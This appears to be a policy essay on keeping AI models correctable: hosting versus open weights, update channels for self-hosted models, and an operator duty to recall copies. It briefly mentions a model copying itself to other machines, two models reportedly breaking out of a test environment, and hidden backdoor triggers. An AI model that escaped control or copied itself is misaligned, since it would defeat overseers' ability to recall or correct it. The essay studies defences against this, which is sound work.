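A developer that can withdraw a model may still choose not to. Replacing a four-day-old update is much cheaper than giving up a profitable product. O'Brien and colleagues list lost revenue, a damaged reputation, legal claims, and customers leaving for less cautious competitors as deterrents. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to act once a model is part of many other services. That reluctance is an argument for giving someone else the legal power to order a withdrawal, although the Fable 5 suspension showed that a government may use such a power on disputed grounds.

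Hosting also keeps a model under control only as long as nobody else has the weights. A thief could copy them, or a capable model might copy itself to other machines, and the developer could not recall those copies, just as it cannot recall downloads. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. That is different from copying weights, but it makes it harder to assume that a developer's servers are secure.

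Theft would damage correctability less than open release in one respect, because hospitals and businesses would presumably not run stolen copies. The developer could still correct nearly all the copies doing ordinary work. But it could not correct the copies run by the thief, who may be the most dangerous user. Hosting therefore protects better against accidents and ordinary faults than against a hostile state that is good at stealing files.

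People misuse hosted models too, as Anthropic's millions of account bans suggest. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed GPT-4's protections through its provider's own retraining service. A provider can detect such an attack, close the account and change the service for everyone, but it can't undo harm that has already happened. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a user has circulated the design for a pathogen, containment has failed, and the company can only make the next case less likely.

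### What a reversible choice is worth

A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time but can't take them back afterward. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry one of the defining features of open-weight risk management. Hosting therefore has option value, which is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. A two-year example with invented numbers illustrates this.

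Suppose open release brings benefits worth 10 a year. Hosting brings 8, because some people can't use a hosted service or don't want to. With probability p, somebody discovers a serious flaw at the end of the first year. If the weights are public, nobody can stop the copies. They still bring their usual benefit in the second year, but the flaw causes harm worth 100. If the model is hosted, the developer shuts it down and the second year brings nothing. The expected totals are:

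- Open release: 10 + 10 − 100p = 20 − 100p
- Hosting: 8 + 8(1 − p) = 16 − 8p

Hosting and open release are equal when 92p = 4, so hosting is better if p is more than about 4.3%. At 5%, hosting is the right choice even though, 19 times out of 20, no flaw will appear and open release would have brought more benefit.

The answer changes if operators can stop some of the downloaded copies. Let c be the share of copies that operators switch off as soon as somebody finds the flaw. Those copies bring neither harm nor benefit in the second year. The expected total for open release rises to 20 − (100 − 90c)p, and hosting is better when p exceeds 4 ÷ (92 − 90c).

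| Share of copies stopped | Hosting is better if the chance of a flaw exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| 50% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 98% or more | No value: open release is always better |

Stopping half the copies only doubles the threshold, while stopping nine in ten raises it more than eightfold. These figures assume every copy does equal harm. If the operators who ignore a recall are also the most reckless, stopping half the copies will prevent less than half the harm.

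A developer's reluctance to shut down a flawed hosted model similarly weakens the case for hosting. If the chance of a shutdown is only 50%, and leaving the model running also causes a loss of 100, the threshold rises from 4.3% to 8.7%.

A developer could also host the model for one year and publish the weights if no flaw has appeared. The expected total is then 8 + 10(1 − p), or 18 − 10p. This beats permanent hosting unless a flaw is certain, and it beats immediate release once p is above about 2.2%. So the example is a better argument for waiting than for never publishing. But the example covers only two years, and any flaw appears after the first. A flaw that stayed hidden until the third year would be discovered after the weights were public.

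Nobody knows the real values, and the result depends heavily on how much harm a flaw would do. If that harm were 5 instead of 100, open release would be better at any probability. The argument therefore applies to models that could do great harm and gives little reason to restrict the rest.

### Added risk over models already public

Supporters of open release object that the 100 should include only the harm that the release adds, which researchers call marginal risk. If attackers could do four-fifths of the damage with models they already have, the release would add only 20, and hosting would be better only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 33%.

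The tests of gpt-oss-120b illustrate the objection. According to Zhang, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's hosted o3 on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, so someone who had already downloaded one of them would have gained little from gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's researchers nevertheless concluded that releasing it could add some new biological capability.

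Zhang notes that it is hard to agree on a baseline for such comparisons. The baseline also tends to move in one direction, because every open release makes the next one look less significant and nobody can withdraw the earlier ones. Keeping one model on its developer's servers may therefore only delay open access to similar capabilities. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by six months to a year. Defenders can still use those months to fix the vulnerabilities that the hosted model has found.

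The marginal-risk objection is strong for misuse of a model's knowledge, but much weaker for faults in how thousands of copies might behave on their own. An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge can get it from any model that has it. But if a hospital's model leaves out drug allergies, it doesn't help that other models are public, unless the hospital would otherwise have used one with a similar fault. A misaligned disposition may likewise be specific to one model and its derivatives.

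### What Dario Amodei asked for

The open letter of July 2026 followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading American ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign. Critics accused it of protecting its hosted business from competition. Amodei rejected the charge on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

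In his post, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, he argued, but would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three things instead:

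- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's;
- mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

The measures on chips and distillation mainly address what Amodei called his main concern, that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI. The tests would check for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and he thought they would work only if they were global and included China.

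Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology broad access would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver.

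His position is more moderate than his critics suggested. He wrote that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", yet he did not ask developers to keep capable models hosted. He wanted tests to determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. But a flaw could still appear a year after release in a model that passed every test. Commercial interest alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they, like Anthropic, earn their money from hosted models.

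### Access by tiers

Toh and Jain propose restricting downloads directly, with regulators sorting AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could anonymously download systems in the learning tier, which would have deliberately limited capability. The exploration tier, for research and business, would require registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Some of its models could have open weights. The frontier tier would contain the most capable systems. Their weights would not be publicly available, but vetted organisations would get logged, revocable access.

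The highest of four ratings determines a system's tier. The ratings cover its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. A model of moderate capability would therefore belong in the frontier tier if it worked for long periods with authority to act without human supervision. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify the ratings.

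The idea is also expressed as a formula that limits breadth of access, on a scale from 0, meaning nobody may use the system, to 1, meaning anyone may download it. The permitted maximum falls as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. At some level of capability it reaches 0, and nobody should build the system. The formula has no numerical values, so regulators would still have to decide how much to restrict access for a given risk.

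Toh and Jain concede that weights leak, that some developers will publish them regardless, and that restrictions concentrate capability in fewer hands. They expect their scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

Toh and Jain's proposal would also put a system offered for running critical infrastructure in the frontier tier because of its field, even if its capability were modest. A power company has an unusually strong reason to want a copy that keeps working when its supplier has trouble, but it would face the tightest restrictions on getting one. The proposal allows structured access agreements, which might let the company keep a licensed copy on its own machines. But somebody would have to be able to update and revoke that copy, and Toh and Jain don't explain how.

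## The case for update channels to self-hosted models

A power company that keeps a licensed copy of a model on its own machines still needs a way to get it repaired. People who favour update channels would let operators keep their copies and have the supplier send them notices, fixes and replacement weights. Each operator would choose when to install the fixes and weights. Much of the other software in a hospital or a power station already works this way. If the supplier disappears, the software keeps running without new fixes, so the operator has time to find another source of repairs.

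The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* includes a modest form of the idea. Besides halting downloads, a developer can publish a safer version of a model so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. This works only if operators hear about the new version and install it. An update channel would make them much more likely to hear about it and would make installing it somewhat easier.

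### From a discovered flaw to a repaired copy

Suppose again that the imaginary hospital network's model drops drug allergies from summaries of very long records. With a full channel, the repair would take eight steps.

1. Before anything goes wrong, the developer gives each version a stable identifier. A name is too loose, because people share compressed and retrained files under the same name. A cryptographic hash works better. It is a short string computed from the file, and in practice no two different files have the same one.
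2. The developer publishes a notice with the hashes of the faulty versions, the severity of the fault, the derivatives it knows to be affected, and advice for the meantime. It might tell hospitals to stop summarising records above a certain length.
3. Once the repair is ready, the developer publishes a manifest, a small file that lists the name, size and hash of every file in the repair. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key.
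4. The hospital's software downloads the manifest and the files, checks the signature and recomputes the hashes.
5. The technicians redo their local training if necessary, then test the result on the hospital's own records.
6. They install it on two of the 40 servers, then on ten, then on the rest.
7. They keep the old version on disk, so that they can roll back if the new one turns out to be worse.
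8. The hospital reports which version it now runs, or that it declined the repair and why.

The second step is harder for the hospital because it retrained its model. The retrained file has a hash that no developer has seen, so the hospital's software will find no match in the notice unless the technicians recorded the original model's hash. Hugging Face lets people who upload a derivative name the model it came from, which would help a developer find affected derivatives, but uploaders can leave that field blank. The platform hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Researchers are also developing ways to work out a model's ancestry from its weights. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can evade these methods with some effort, and that the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt them.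 Most people who publish a derivative have no reason to hide where it came from, so even a method that can be evaded could find many derivatives.

The hospital should test the model after the local training, because that training may undo part of the repair. It may also weaken the model's safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss such damage. A test for the known fault is more useful here. If the repaired model handles 300 very long records without dropping an allergy, the technicians can be about 95% confident that it drops one in fewer than 1% of such records.

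The gradual rollout is meant to catch faults that nobody thought to test for. If the network produces 2,000 summaries a day, the first two of its 40 servers to be updated handle about 100 of them. A new fault that affects one summary in 50 has an 87% chance of appearing on the first day, and the clinicians who sign off the documents may notice it while the other 38 servers are still running the old version. But the old version still omits allergies from summaries, so a slower rollout leaves patients exposed to that danger for longer. The severity rating in the notice should help operators decide how fast to roll out the update.

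The final report gives the developer a minimum count of repaired copies, which it would otherwise lack. Some hospitals will not want to tell a foreign company which models they run. They could instead report to a health authority, which would pass on only the totals.

### Signing roles, thresholds and expiry dates

A manifest is useful only if attackers can't forge it or keep operators from seeing it. The Update Framework (TUF), a widely known design for securing software updates, grew out of an updater for the anonymity network Tor. It can protect a file of weights like any other file, though nothing in it is specific to AI.

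TUF splits responsibility for authenticating an update among four roles, each with its own keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* defines what each role signs.

| Role | What it signs | Use in a model channel |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Changes rarely, for example when someone loses a key |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files to download | Lists the repaired weights, filters and adapters |
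| Snapshot | The current version of every targets list | Stops an attacker from pairing new weights with an outdated filter |
| Timestamp | The hash and size of the current snapshot | A small file that a computer signs again at short intervals |

The hospital's software downloads the timestamp file first. If nothing has changed, it stops. Otherwise it downloads the snapshot, then the targets list and finally the weights, checking each file against the one before. Because the software has the size of the weights before downloading them, it can also stop an endless download that an attacker sends to fill the hospital's disks.

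A role can require signatures from several keys, and the minimum number is its threshold. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing any given key. If the developer signs releases with a single key, the thief has a 5% chance of being able to forge a release. If the developer gives five people a key each and requires three signatures, the chance falls to about 0.12%. The developer can also lose two keys and still publish. This calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five people kept their keys in the same office.

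The expiry dates protect against an attacker who controls the hospital's connection and keeps sending it last month's files. Every signature would be genuine, but the hospital wouldn't learn about the allergy fault. TUF's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack. If the timestamp file expires after a day, the hospital's software will detect by the next day that it may be missing an update. It still can't get the repair through the blocked connection, but the technicians can try another source or phone the developer. Expiry also reveals failures that aren't attacks, such as a developer going out of business and no longer signing files.

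TUF leaves the handling of such an error to the operator's own update software. The hospital can have its software warn the technicians while the model keeps running. Expiry dates are therefore compatible with independence, because when one passes, the hospital loses only its assurance that it has the latest news. If the copy shut itself down instead, the hospital's permission to use the model would depend on someone renewing the date.

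TUF's protection against old files is compatible with the seventh step above. To stop an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known weakness, the software rejects any update information older than what it has already received. When a developer needs operators to go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it can sign a new targets list that points to the old weights. The hospital's software accepts this list because it is newer than the previous one, and an attacker without the keys can't produce such a list.

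The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. A developer could let Nvidia sign compressed versions of its model without letting it sign the originals. A hospital group could set up a role for its own retrained versions. A small developer doesn't have to adopt the whole design at once. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* points out that people can borrow the design's ideas about key protection, delegation or freeze attacks separately.

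### What a signature on a model proves

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of a tool for signing AI models. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, settings and the table that turns text into numbers. The tool computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone with the model can then check that no files are missing or have changed since the model was signed.

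A valid signature shows the hospital that the repair came from someone who holds the developer's key and that nobody changed it on the way. This rules out a damaged download or a stranger's file posted under the developer's name. The signature doesn't show that the model is safe. If someone planted a hidden trigger during training, or the model has a misaligned disposition, the developer will unknowingly sign the flawed model. A signature alone also doesn't show that a version is current, because last year's faulty model still has a valid one, and TUF's timestamps are added for this reason.

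The developer's signature also stops matching once the hospital retrains the weights. The technicians then have to sign their own version, and ideally record the hash of the original next to it. A chain of these records would show who modified a model and in what order. Casper and colleagues note that the people who modify an open-weight model often work in different jurisdictions. If harmful behaviour turned up later, investigators could use the chain to find out whom to ask, but not to identify which change caused it.

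### What to send, and how long it takes

A repair can be as large as the model or as small as a paragraph of text. A model with 120 billion weights at 4 bits each is 60 gigabytes, which takes 2 hours and 40 minutes to download at 50 megabits per second. An adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded alongside the original ones, takes about half a minute at the same speed. The sizes below are illustrative.

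| What the developer sends | Size | Time at 50 Mbit/s | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement weights | 60 GB | 2.7 hours | Disk space for two versions, and time to repeat any local training |
| Difference file, if 5% of the weights changed | 7 GB | 19 minutes | The exact original file |
| External filter with 1 billion weights | 500 MB | 80 seconds | Computing power to check each request |
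| Adapter | 200 MB | 32 seconds | The version of the model it was made for |
| New system prompt | 10 kB | Less than a second | A way to combine it with the operator's own instructions |

The difference file has to record which weights changed and their new values. With ideal compression, recording which weights changed takes about 0.29 bits for every weight in the model, and recording the new values takes up to 0.20, which comes to roughly 7 gigabytes for 120 billion weights. If half the weights changed, the file would be 44 gigabytes, and the developer might as well send the whole model. Retraining tends to move nearly every weight slightly, though many of the small changes disappear when the developer rounds the weights to 4 bits. The saving therefore depends heavily on how the developer made the repair.

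A difference file would also be useless to the hospital, which no longer runs the original weights. The technicians could have avoided this by keeping their local training in a separate adapter and leaving the original file unchanged. They could then install new weights under the adapter, but they would have to retest it and probably retrain it, because they had fitted it to the old weights.

A developer can send smaller corrections sooner than new weights. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt before it restored the previous version. A developer could likewise send operators a revised system prompt on the day it confirms a fault, then a filter, and new weights some weeks later. Casper and colleagues call filters trivial to disable for anyone who holds the weights. That is a serious objection when the operator is an attacker, but a hospital that wants to catch missing allergies has no reason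 to switch the filter off. It is less clear whether an adapter removes a flaw or only hides it.

For most operators, file size matters less than it appears from the table. The hospital would download the full weights once and copy them over its internal network, which takes eight minutes per server at 1 gigabit a second. Downloading them separately to all 40 servers over the outside line would take more than four days. Retraining and testing could easily take longer than a well-organised download. Size matters more to whoever pays for distribution, because sending full weights to 10,000 operators means moving 600 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the adapter.

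It also matters where connections are poor. At 2 megabits a second, downloading the full model takes almost three days, and a courier with a memory stick would often be faster. Some power stations and military sites deliberately have no outside connection. Their technicians would download the repair elsewhere, check the signatures, copy the files to a drive and carry it in. A machine inside would repeat the checks before passing the files on, in case someone had tampered with the drive.

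Short expiry dates don't suit delivery by courier. If the drive takes three days to arrive, a timestamp that lasts one day will expire before it gets there. A site with weekly deliveries could accept timestamps that last ten days, so that a missed delivery would soon raise an alarm, but it might then take ten days to notice a blocked channel instead of one. The site also needs its own reliable clock, because expiry checks don't work if the software has the wrong date. The courier can carry reports back.

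### Channels already in use

Phone and computer makers have run update channels to local models for some time. Apple builds a language model into its operating systems and updates it along with them. In 2025 it opened that model to app developers and let them train adapters of about 160 megabytes, each of which worked with only one version of the model. Developers therefore had to train a new adapter whenever Apple changed the model, and the hospital's technicians would have to do the same when their model was updated.

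Google's small model Gemini Nano runs on Android phones through AICore, a system service that downloads and updates the model for apps. Chrome also downloads the model, separately from the browser. It downloads each new version in the background while the old one keeps working, then switches over. It downloads the whole model each time because the weights can differ so much between versions that downloading only the changes would save little.

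Microsoft delivers Phi Silica, a small language model for certain Windows PCs, through Windows Update. Each release has its own version number and support page, with separate packages for different makes of processor. This comes close to the first few steps of the channel described above. Administrators of company PCs can also generally try Windows updates on a test group first, much like the gradual rollout.

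These channels show that companies can routinely replace models on other people's devices, but they are much weaker evidence that a voluntary channel would work. Apple, Google and Microsoft control the surrounding software. Owners don't retrain the model's weights, and most never make decisions about the model or even know its version. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these advantages, and its models are often far larger.

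Open-weight models have patchier update channels. Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's files, and an operator can request a specific version by its identifier. A developer can mark a model as superseded, and its page then links to the newer one. If the developer requires people to request access, the platform also shares their contact details with the developer, who can use them as a mailing list for warnings. But the list leaves out anyone who got the files from someone else.

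Programs that run models locally mostly leave updates to the user. Ollama downloads a model by name and keeps using that copy until the user asks for it again. Another popular program, llama.cpp, opens whatever file the user points it to. This helps resilience, because neither program needs anyone's approval to start a model already on disk, but it also lets an operator run a withdrawn version for years without seeing a warning. Withdrawing a faulty model can make this worse if the developer deletes its page, which is the first place an operator might look for a warning. It would be better to remove the weights but keep the page and post the notice there.

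Programs that run self-hosted models would be better if they checked a signed list of known flaws at startup and showed a warning if they found a match. The model would still run. Operators who didn't want to reveal what they use could download the whole list and search it locally.

### When the developer stops publishing

All this assumes that someone keeps producing repairs. A developer may go bankrupt or lose interest in an old model, or its government may order it to stop. China's draft export controls of October 2026 illustrate the last risk, which matters because many organisations abroad depend on Chinese open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) described the draft as a sign that Beijing could shut off the supply, though it wasn't doing so yet.

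The draft, published on 16 October, would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted an analyst who said that "core" large models would be prohibited and "important" ones restricted. The prohibited group includes core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data. Most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, according to the commerce ministry, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

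AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that Beijing's export controls would cover models deployed overseas but not access to hosted models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. They would also exempt technology that is already public. A foreign hospital could therefore keep a Chinese model it had already downloaded, and the files could continue to circulate.

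A repaired set of weights, however, is a new file. Unless the ministries treat it as part of the earlier release, a developer whose model contains restricted technology might need a licence to send it abroad, while the faulty version stayed freely available. The developer could still correct the hosted version for foreign customers immediately, so only the operators who had chosen self-hosting for independence would be left without a fix. A written warning would presumably be easier to send than new weights.

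None of this is inevitable. Public comments were due by 15 November, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted on 22 October that the ministries had not issued a final catalogue. Beijing also has reasons to keep open models available. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes its support for open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on computing hardware. But officials were considering restrictions before the draft appeared. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), in July they had discussed curbs on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, with options that went as far as barring public release. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the American think tank CNAS, examines the implications for AI sovereignty. A country that relies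 on these models should count the loss of repairs among those implications, as well as the loss of future models.

An organization other than the developer could take over the update channel. Hugging Face could keep old versions available and publish warnings. A company that already adapts other developers' models, such as Nvidia, which adapted GLM-5.2, could produce repairs and sell support. A health ministry or an association of hospitals could do the same for the few models its hospitals use. Any of them could send out notices, filters and new system prompts almost immediately, but repairing the weights would be much harder without the developer's training data and methods.

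The successor would also need operators' software to accept its signature. TUF allows this if the developer prepares for it. Suppose there are five root keys and any three can appoint new signers. The developer holds two, and a model-sharing platform, a university and a hospital association abroad hold one each. While the developer is active, it needs only one of the others to make a change. If it stops responding, the three outsiders can appoint a successor. They could also take over the channel while the developer was still active, so it would have to trust them not to. Without such an arrangement, every operator has to install a new key by hand and decide which would-be successor to trust.

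### A channel that binds nobody

The main objection to update channels is that operators decide whether to install the updates. A criminal who removed a model's safeguards will not install a version that restores them. A small firm may ignore an update notice because its copy seems to work.

How much this matters depends on what the flaw can do and who runs the faulty copies. In the earlier comparison of open release with hosting, stopping half the faulty copies did little to strengthen the case for open release, while stopping nine in ten strengthened it a great deal. Roughly the same arithmetic applies to copies that operators repair promptly, so a channel that reaches only the most conscientious operators changes little, at least for a flaw that could do great harm. Even partial uptake is worth having for a model that misses drug allergies, because each hospital's repair protects its own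 patients.

The notice is more persuasive if it includes a test that reproduces the fault. A technician who sees the hospital's own copy omit a patient's allergy doesn't have to take the developer's word that the fault exists. This works less well for the flaws that worry people most. If the developer has found a hidden trigger phrase, publishing it would also reveal it to attackers. A misaligned disposition may not appear in any test short enough to send.

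Licence terms could require operators to install urgent fixes, but somebody would have to find the operators and enforce the terms. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers to document their models and communicate risks to downstream users. This supports notifying operators about fixes, but does not require them to act on the notice.

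The most convincing reply is that operators often answer to an authority other than the developer. A health ministry could order public hospitals to install a critical fix within three days or switch the model off, and check their reports for compliance. The developer would supply the fix but could not shut anyone down, and the power to enforce the order would stay with the ministry, which the hospitals already obey. A ministry can do this only for operators it knows about, and it still needs a plan for keeping the hospitals running if the fix is late or makes things worse.

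## The case for making recall capacity part of resilience

A health ministry that orders hospitals to fix or stop a faulty model within three days assumes that each hospital knows where its copies are, can switch them off and can manage without them. Supporters of the fourth view want hospitals, banks, power companies and other critical services to demonstrate all three before they depend on a self-hosted model. Each operator would need recall capacity, meaning the equipment, staff and authority to stop or replace every copy within a stated time.

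### The argument in steps

1. A resilient service has to continue safely, and a hospital whose summaries keep arriving without the patients' allergies is running but isn't safe.
2. Spare copies protect a service against failures that strike one machine at a time, such as a broken disk.
3. Identical copies share every flaw in their weights, so a single flaw can make all of them fail together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure: one cause disables many supposedly independent systems.
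4. When such a flaw comes to light, an operator that can't stop or replace its copies has to keep using them.
5. A fallback of this kind therefore fails the test of resilience for shared flaws, and critical services should have to show that they can recall their copies while the service continues.

In the imaginary hospital network, adding copies protects against broken hardware but not against a serious flaw in the model they share. If each of the 40 servers is down 2% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 35 will be working less than 0.02% of the time. But if the shared model has a 5% chance each year of turning out to be seriously flawed, the network has the same chance of losing every copy at once, whether it has 40 servers or 80.

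European law already leans toward counting recall capacity as part of resilience. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the explanatory text of the EU's AI Act, lists mechanisms that safely interrupt a system's operation among the ways to make it robust. This precedent helps answer critics who could object that the argument relies on stretching the definition of resilience.

The last step is more open to challenge. A fallback that fails against shared flaws may still work when a supplier goes bankrupt, and a hospital with 40 copies it can't recall may be better off than one with no fallback. So the argument supports adding recall capacity to self-hosted copies, but not taking copies away from operators who lack it, unless the likely flaws are worse than the outages.

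### Why the duty should fall on operators

Developers couldn't meet a recall duty, because it would require them to reach everyone who has downloaded a model, and they don't know who runs the copies, let alone the derivatives. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that copies also spread through mirror sites, torrents and peer-to-peer networks.

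An operator's duty is much easier to meet, because it covers only the operator's own copies. The hospital network has 40 copies on its own servers. Its technicians could list them in an afternoon, and an inspector could check the list. The duty would still apply if the developer went out of business, and it wouldn't give anyone outside the hospital a way to switch the copies off.

A duty on banks to control their own copies would also do nothing about copies that attackers run. For example, in September and October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

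The benefit of an operator's duty therefore depends on how much of the possible harm could come from the copies it covers. Suppose critical services run only 10% of a model's copies, but those copies could do 60% of the possible harm because they have access to patient records and power networks. Recalling all of them would remove 60% of the danger. If a flaw mainly helps criminals, recalling those copies might remove almost none of it.

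### What American companies knew about their copies

The best recent evidence on how well companies keep track of self-hosted models comes from an investigation with a different purpose. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the report as the result of an inquiry that began in April.

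The chairs compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairs as warning that if the AI models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, however, the chairs attribute the years and the billions to the earlier hardware, and write that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work". They do expect derivatives to be far harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

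The companies' answers support the shorter estimate, at least for well-run technology firms. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash said it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. This is one company's estimate about one model, and a country could still need years if thousands of organisations first had to find out which models they were running.

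It can be hard to find out which models a company relies on. DoorDash and the rental platform Airbnb had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their purchasing records wouldn't reveal the Chinese models they used. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and customers learned this only after an outside developer identified the original model.

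To deal with this, the chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The list would help any operator that had to recall a model, but excluding Chinese models would not help a hospital whose American model had a dangerous flaw.

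The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Officials hoped the publicity would discourage use without a formal restriction. An inventory for recalls can stay private, and probably should, because attackers could also use a public list to find hospitals that run a model with a known weakness.

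### What an operator would have to do

A workable duty would have five parts.

- Keep an inventory. It should list every copy, including switched-off spares and test machines, with the hash of the original model, the hash of any retrained version and the systems each copy can reach. Suppliers would have to declare the models inside their products, or the operator could miss a case like Composer 2.
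- Name someone with authority. One person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should be able to order a stop without asking anyone else. It shouldn't be the manager whose performance depends on keeping the service up.
- Set a maximum time to stop. The clock runs from the arrival of a credible warning until the last copy stops answering. Replacement needs a separate and longer limit, as DoorDash's six months suggest.
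- Keep a second fallback of different origin. It must not descend from the same weights. It could be another developer's model, older software or people.
- Rehearse. On an ordinary working day, the operator switches the copies off, runs the service on the second fallback and records how long everything takes.

The second fallback is likely to cost the most, but it makes a stop bearable. Suppose the hospital's hosted service is unavailable for 14 days in an average year, and flaws keep the local copies out of use for 10 days. If these events are independent, the hospital has neither for about nine hours a year. A second fallback that works 95% of the time cuts that to less than half an hour. This benefit disappears if both fallbacks are derived from the same model, because a single flaw would stop both.

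Drills are mainly useful for finding faults in the recall procedure that a written plan would not reveal. For example, many server systems automatically restart a program that stops, so a technician might shut down 40 copies and find them running again a minute later. Drills are weaker evidence that a recall will succeed. After ten successful drills in a row, managers can be 95% confident only that the chance of failure is below about 26%.

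An operator could automate part of this with leases, but a technician with a list and a tested shutdown command also counts as recall capacity.

### Target times for the hospital network

Suppose again that the allergy warning arrives on day five of the two-week loss of the hosted service. With a recall plan, the network might aim for these targets.

| Stage | Time since the warning | What happens |
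|---|---|---|
| Identify | 30 minutes | A technician matches the hash in the warning to the inventory |
| Decide | 1 hour | The senior doctor on call for IT safety, or a deputy, orders a stop |
| Stop | 1 hour 15 minutes | Technicians shut down all 40 copies and check that none still answers |
| Switch | 2 hours | Urgent work moves to the second fallback |
| Trace | 24 hours | Staff list every summary the faulty version drafted, and clinicians recheck the allergies |
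| Replace | 14 days | A repaired or different model enters service in stages |

The second fallback can be modest. If 200 of the network's 2,000 daily summaries are urgent and a trained clerk needs 15 minutes for each, the work takes 50 hours a day, which seven people could do in eight-hour shifts. For the other 1,800 patients, clinicians would have to read the full record or wait.

The time limit matters because errors accumulate. Suppose the model omits an allergy from one summary in 200, which is ten a day. Stopping it within 75 minutes allows fewer than one more omission on average, while a three-day limit allows 30. Clinicians who sign off the summaries would catch some of these, but they rely on the summaries because the records are too long to reread.

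Not every flaw needs such a fast response. The network could take a month to deal with a model that writes clumsy letters, but if a flawed copy can change prescriptions, the network should cut it off within minutes.

Good preparation also lets the network act on weaker evidence. Suppose leaving a flawed model running would cause 1,000 units of harm, and stopping it without a fallback would cause 100. Stopping makes sense only if the warning is more than 10% likely to be true. If a rehearsed fallback reduces the harm from stopping to 5 units, the threshold falls to 0.5%. The lower threshold is especially useful when the warning is about a misaligned disposition, which the hospital may be unable to confirm for itself.

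### What existing laws require

Several laws already impose parts of this duty, though on different people. Some deal with keeping a service running and others with correcting it.

| Law | Continuity | Correction | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Resilience to faults; backups are one option | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall; suspend use | Provider and deployer |
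| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nothing in Article 93 | The Commission may request withdrawal or recall | Provider |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Essential functions stay available after an incident | Security updates during a support period | Manufacturer |
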